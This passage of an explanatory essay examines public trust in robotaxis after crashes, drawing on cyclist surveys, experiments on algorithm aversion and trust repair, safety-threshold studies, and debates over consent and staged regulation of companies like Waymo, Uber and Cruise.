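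In the second survey, BikePGH asked people whether the death had changed their opinion about sharing the road with these cars. About 60% said no, 37% said their opinion had worsened, and nearly 3% said it had improved. Yet respondents in 2019 felt slightly safer around the cars than those in 2017 had, and still safer than around human drivers. Approval of the city as a testing ground stayed at about 70%.

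Both results can be true, because people may have thought less of the cars in March 2018 and then got used to them. The share who had cycled alongside one had risen from 35% to 53%. Many described these encounters as unremarkable, and complaints about cars passing too close had become rare. In their comments, people blamed Uber more than the technology. Several objected to how the company had handled the death, and one accused it of darkening the video it released to make it seem impossible to have seen the victim.

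Other things had also changed between the two surveys. Uber stopped testing on the streets after the crash, so most later encounters were with cars from another company, Argo AI. BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in January 2018 a truck ran a red light and hit an Argo car, sending people to hospital. The two surveys also reached different people. Respondents chose to take part, and nearly half of those in 2019 were members of BikePGH, so they may have been unusually well informed. The comparison is good evidence that a fatal accident elsewhere need not turn people against cars they meet every day, but poor evidence for the size of the effect.

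Studies of social media show a sharper reaction. In a 2021 paper, Penmetsa and colleagues compared Twitter posts from before and after the Uber and Tesla crashes of March 2018, and found that posts about the technology turned more negative. But a crash also changes who posts. If 1,000 enthusiasts post about self-driving cars on a normal day, and 9,000 other people join in the day after a death, nearly all of them to comment on the accident, the average post would become much more negative even if nobody had changed their mind.

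### The same failure by a person and by a machine

*Machines versus Humans*, a 2019 paper by Liu, Du and Xu, reports five experiments with 1,267 participants that compared how two groups judged the same crash when only the driver differed. People judged the crash to be more severe when it involved a self-driving car than when it involved a human driver, whether it injured or killed someone, and even when the self-driving car hadn't caused it. The researchers' explanation is that people start with worse feelings about self-driving cars, so a crash upsets them more, and they then take the strength of that reaction as a sign of how bad the crash was.

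A similar pattern appears outside driving. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. People who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than the humans'. They seemed to forgive the same mistakes more readily in a person.

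People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. In a 2020 paper, Awad and colleagues asked who was to blame for crashes in cars that a person and a machine were driving together. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whichever it was. If both had, people blamed the machine less than the person. This fits what happened after Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. How bad a crash seems and whom to blame for it are separate questions, so people can see a company's crash as especially bad and still place much of the blame elsewhere.

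All these experiments use short descriptions or simple tasks, and participants have nothing at stake beyond a small payment. They show people's general tendencies, but not how many would cancel a ride.

### How much safer a machine has to be

Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, Cox found that 64% would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu estimated how much safer in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, also from 2019. They described different levels of traffic risk to 499 people, telling some that people were driving and others that the cars drove themselves, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. They fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents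 hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes works out to 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, just above the tolerable level. The 68% reduction in reportable crashes found by the IIHS researchers works out to about three times as safe, which is below that level. Whether Waymo meets this standard therefore depends on the choice of human benchmark, which few people know about. Neither figure is for deaths, which people may weigh differently.

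Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in a 2021 paper that people want such a high standard of safety partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because most of them think they drive better than average. YouGov's May 2026 poll shows both. In it, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless car, and 72% thought a car they drove themselves was. To someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver, a car five times as safe as that driver will seem only two and a half times as safe as they are.

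It can be reasonable, though, to hold machines to a higher standard. A flaw in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it, whereas a careless person drives only one car. Passengers also give up control, and pedestrians can no longer make eye contact with a driver. A regulator could reasonably require autonomous cars to be safer than human drivers by some margin, especially while the estimates are uncertain. Requiring them to be 100 times safer is harder to justify, because waiting for that would mean accepting many deaths that a somewhat safer car would have prevented.

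### What does the damage

An accident can damage trust because it caused harm, because the machine made a strange mistake, because the company had promised it wouldn't happen again, or because somebody hid it.

Harm clearly affects public trust but does not fully explain it. Fear rose after two deaths in March 2018, and worry fell slightly around the time of Waymo's injury-free recalls in the winter of 2025–26. But AAA's poll showed no visible rise in fear after the Cruise accident, which left a woman severely injured.

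The evidence that a failure's strangeness affects trust is experimental. In a 2006 paper, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. People trusted the aid less when it failed on targets they could easily see than when it failed on difficult ones, even when it was equally accurate overall. If this holds on the road, passing a stopped school bus or driving into water that the sensors had detected should reduce trust more than the collision in Santa Monica, where a child ran out and a human driver might well have hit her too. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction. The reaction would be fairly sensible, because a car that fails at something easy probably has a gap in its design and may fail at other things that nobody thought to check.

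Trust is hardest to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work alongside a robot that made several mistakes and responded to each with an apology, an explanation, a promise to do better or a denial. After repeated mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denial worked worst. A software recall is a promise to do better, backed by an update. Regulators seem to react to repeated failures as the participants did, since one reason California's DMV gave for its ban was that the freeway incidents recurred after Waymo took corrective action.

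An earlier experiment suggests that timing matters as well. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner put 319 people through a simulated evacuation, led by a robot that had already guided them badly. An apology, a promise or an additional reason to trust the robot could each persuade people to follow it again if it came when they next had to decide whether to do so, but not if it came straight after the mistake. For a robotaxi company, this would mean explaining a repair when service reopens, and not only in a press release on the day of the accident. But a simulated robot is very different from a robotaxi, and the study measured whether people followed the robot again without assessing whether they were right to.

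People often follow machines when they shouldn't. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, an emergency robot offered to lead 26 people out of a real building filled with smoke. All of them followed it, although half had seen the same robot perform badly a few minutes earlier. People who say in a survey that they distrust machines may still follow a machine's suggestion when they are in a hurry and have nobody else to ask. An apology that restores trust can be dangerous if the fault is still there.

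Concealment damages trust in a company's honesty. In a 2004 paper, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues studied reactions to job candidates accused of filing a false tax return, either because they didn't know the rules or because they had cheated. An apology worked better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when it was cheating, unless evidence later showed that the candidate was guilty. People take one mistake as weak evidence of incompetence, since everybody makes some, but one lie as strong evidence of dishonesty. A software update that stops a car from misreading cones therefore does nothing to restore trust in a company that has left out part of what happened.

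Pittsburgh's cyclists reacted to Uber in much this way. So did California's DMV to Cruise, whose permits it suspended partly because the company had not disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Concealment therefore mainly damages the company responsible, and can put it out of business while polls about driverless cars in general hardly change.

### Whether society would accept a death

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the day when one of the company's cars kills somebody. According to Futurism, she answered that Waymo talks about when this will happen, not whether, that the company plans for it, and that society would accept it. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that she also stressed that Waymo's safety record is public and challenged other companies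 to publish theirs. In effect, public acceptance of such a death depends on companies being open about safety.

The evidence partly supports the idea that public trust can survive accidents. Driverless car development continued after the Tempe death, and a Pittsburgh group with good reason to identify with the victim still mostly approved of testing. Public worry has eased even as the number of publicised incidents has grown. People also accept about 39,000 deaths a year on US roads, nearly all involving human drivers.

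However, openness hasn't yet persuaded many people that driverless cars are safer. Waymo has published comparisons with human drivers for years, but only 7% of Americans think a driverless car is the safer ride. A safety record on a website probably can't do much to offset a video of a car in a flood. The experiments on severity also suggest that the first death will look worse than a similar one caused by a person, and people will judge it by a standard several times higher than the one they apply to human drivers.

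No accident so far has tested the claim directly, because none has combined a death that a driverless car plainly caused with a company that disclosed everything at once. Uber's car killed someone, but the complaint was partly about the company's conduct, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise's case involved an injury and a failure to disclose, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Another car struck and killed a motorcyclist who had run into a Waymo.

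Waymo also leaves out some of the details that matter most. Its Austin crash report omits the officer's signal, and the company doesn't publish how many closed lanes its cars meet. The public seems to want this kind of detail. In a poll commissioned by a safety campaign, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 74% favoured making companies disclose the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and keep them within those limits, and 61% said that minimum government standards would address their concerns. The campaign wants such rules and may have worded its questions accordingly.

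Mawakana's claim is most believable for a single death with an unusual cause and a prompt, full explanation. It would be much less believable if a Waymo car killed a construction worker in a closed lane, because the company has already told the regulator twice that its cars enter closed lanes, and has released a fix that did not solve the problem.

### Who agreed to the risk

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians, cyclists and road workers don't choose to share the street with it, and the company learns where its cars fail partly by driving them among these people. In medical research, doctors must explain the risks of a trial and get patients' agreement before enrolling them. Critics argue that testing on public roads is also an experiment, and that nobody asked the woman killed in Tempe for her consent. In the University of Texas survey, three in four respondents said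 that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, according to the TBD National Center, and YouGov found that more people opposed driverless taxis in their own town than supported them.

People who favour early deployment usually argue that waiting also leads to deaths. In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars in the US when they were only 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, the early start saved more lives, because the cars came into wide use sooner and improved as they drove. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

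The strength of the argument that delaying driverless cars causes deaths depends on how much they drive. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that RAND used, people driving the same distance would cause about two deaths a year, so pausing the whole fleet for a year would directly lead to at most about two more deaths. If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving and halved the deaths, they would save nearly 2,000 people a year. The argument therefore holds only if caution today delays that wider use. A careless year could delay it longer. Uber's testing stopped after one death, and Cruise's service never recovered from one injury.

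Bystanders also benefit already. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians per mile than average drivers do, so pedestrians are safer when robotaxis replace human-driven cars. At least on ordinary streets, this is a strong answer to the complaint that bystanders bear the risk while companies get the benefit. It doesn't apply to the crew in a closed freeway lane, because there is no comparable record for them.

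Defenders add that 16-year-olds learn on the same roads without their neighbours' consent. The comparison partly holds, since learners are supervised, as test cars are, and must pass a test before driving alone. Robotaxis even have an advantage, because a lesson from one car can reach the whole fleet within weeks, while each teenager has to learn it separately. But a bad software release reaches thousands of cars, while a teenager's bad habit affects only one. Tolerating learners is also fair in a way that tolerating companies' tests isn't, because nearly every driver once put others at the same risk, whereas pedestrians don't impose a comparable risk on companies like Waymo.

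Asking each person for consent is impossible, as it is for trucks or new junctions. The questions that can be settled are who decides for them and how much risk they may be asked to bear before anyone knows how safe the cars are. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 paper by London and Danks, addresses the second question by proposing a staged system modelled on drug approval. Simulation and closed tracks take the place of laboratory work. A company then introduces its cars in a few limited settings under close supervision, as doctors first give a new drug to a small group, and earns permission for wider use as evidence comes in. Regulators keep watching and can withdraw approval. London and Danks prefer this to fixed standards because a self-driving system's performance depends on its surroundings in ways that nobody can fully specify in advance.

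California's permits, with their mileage at each stage, now look rather like this scheme. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because driving software changes every few months after approval and a pill doesn't, so later monitoring matters more than the trials before it. Staging also only partly answers the critics' complaint. It limits the number of people exposed while the cars are least understood, but those people haven't given consent as patients in a drug trial have.

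In *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Stilgoe examined the aftermath of a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and asked who was learning from it, what they were learning and how. Companies' machines learn from public roads all the time, while society learns much more slowly, often only from crashes and whatever the company chooses to release. For Stilgoe, governing the technology in the public interest means improving how society learns, instead of assuming the cars will progress by themselves if people leave them alone.

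If companies use public streets to find out where their cars fail, it seems fair that the public should get to know the results. This would let people and their representatives object to something specific, though it would not amount to consent. Pittsburgh's cyclists split evenly over whether to limit the cars to 25 mph and whether to require two operators, but overwhelmingly agreed that companies should report their cars' limitations and incidents too minor for the police. BikePGH doubted that the city had the power to require this, and proposed asking the companies to agree to it in return for using the streets. Local influence has been even weaker elsewhere. In Austin, Waymo refused the school district's request to stay off the roads during school-bus hours.
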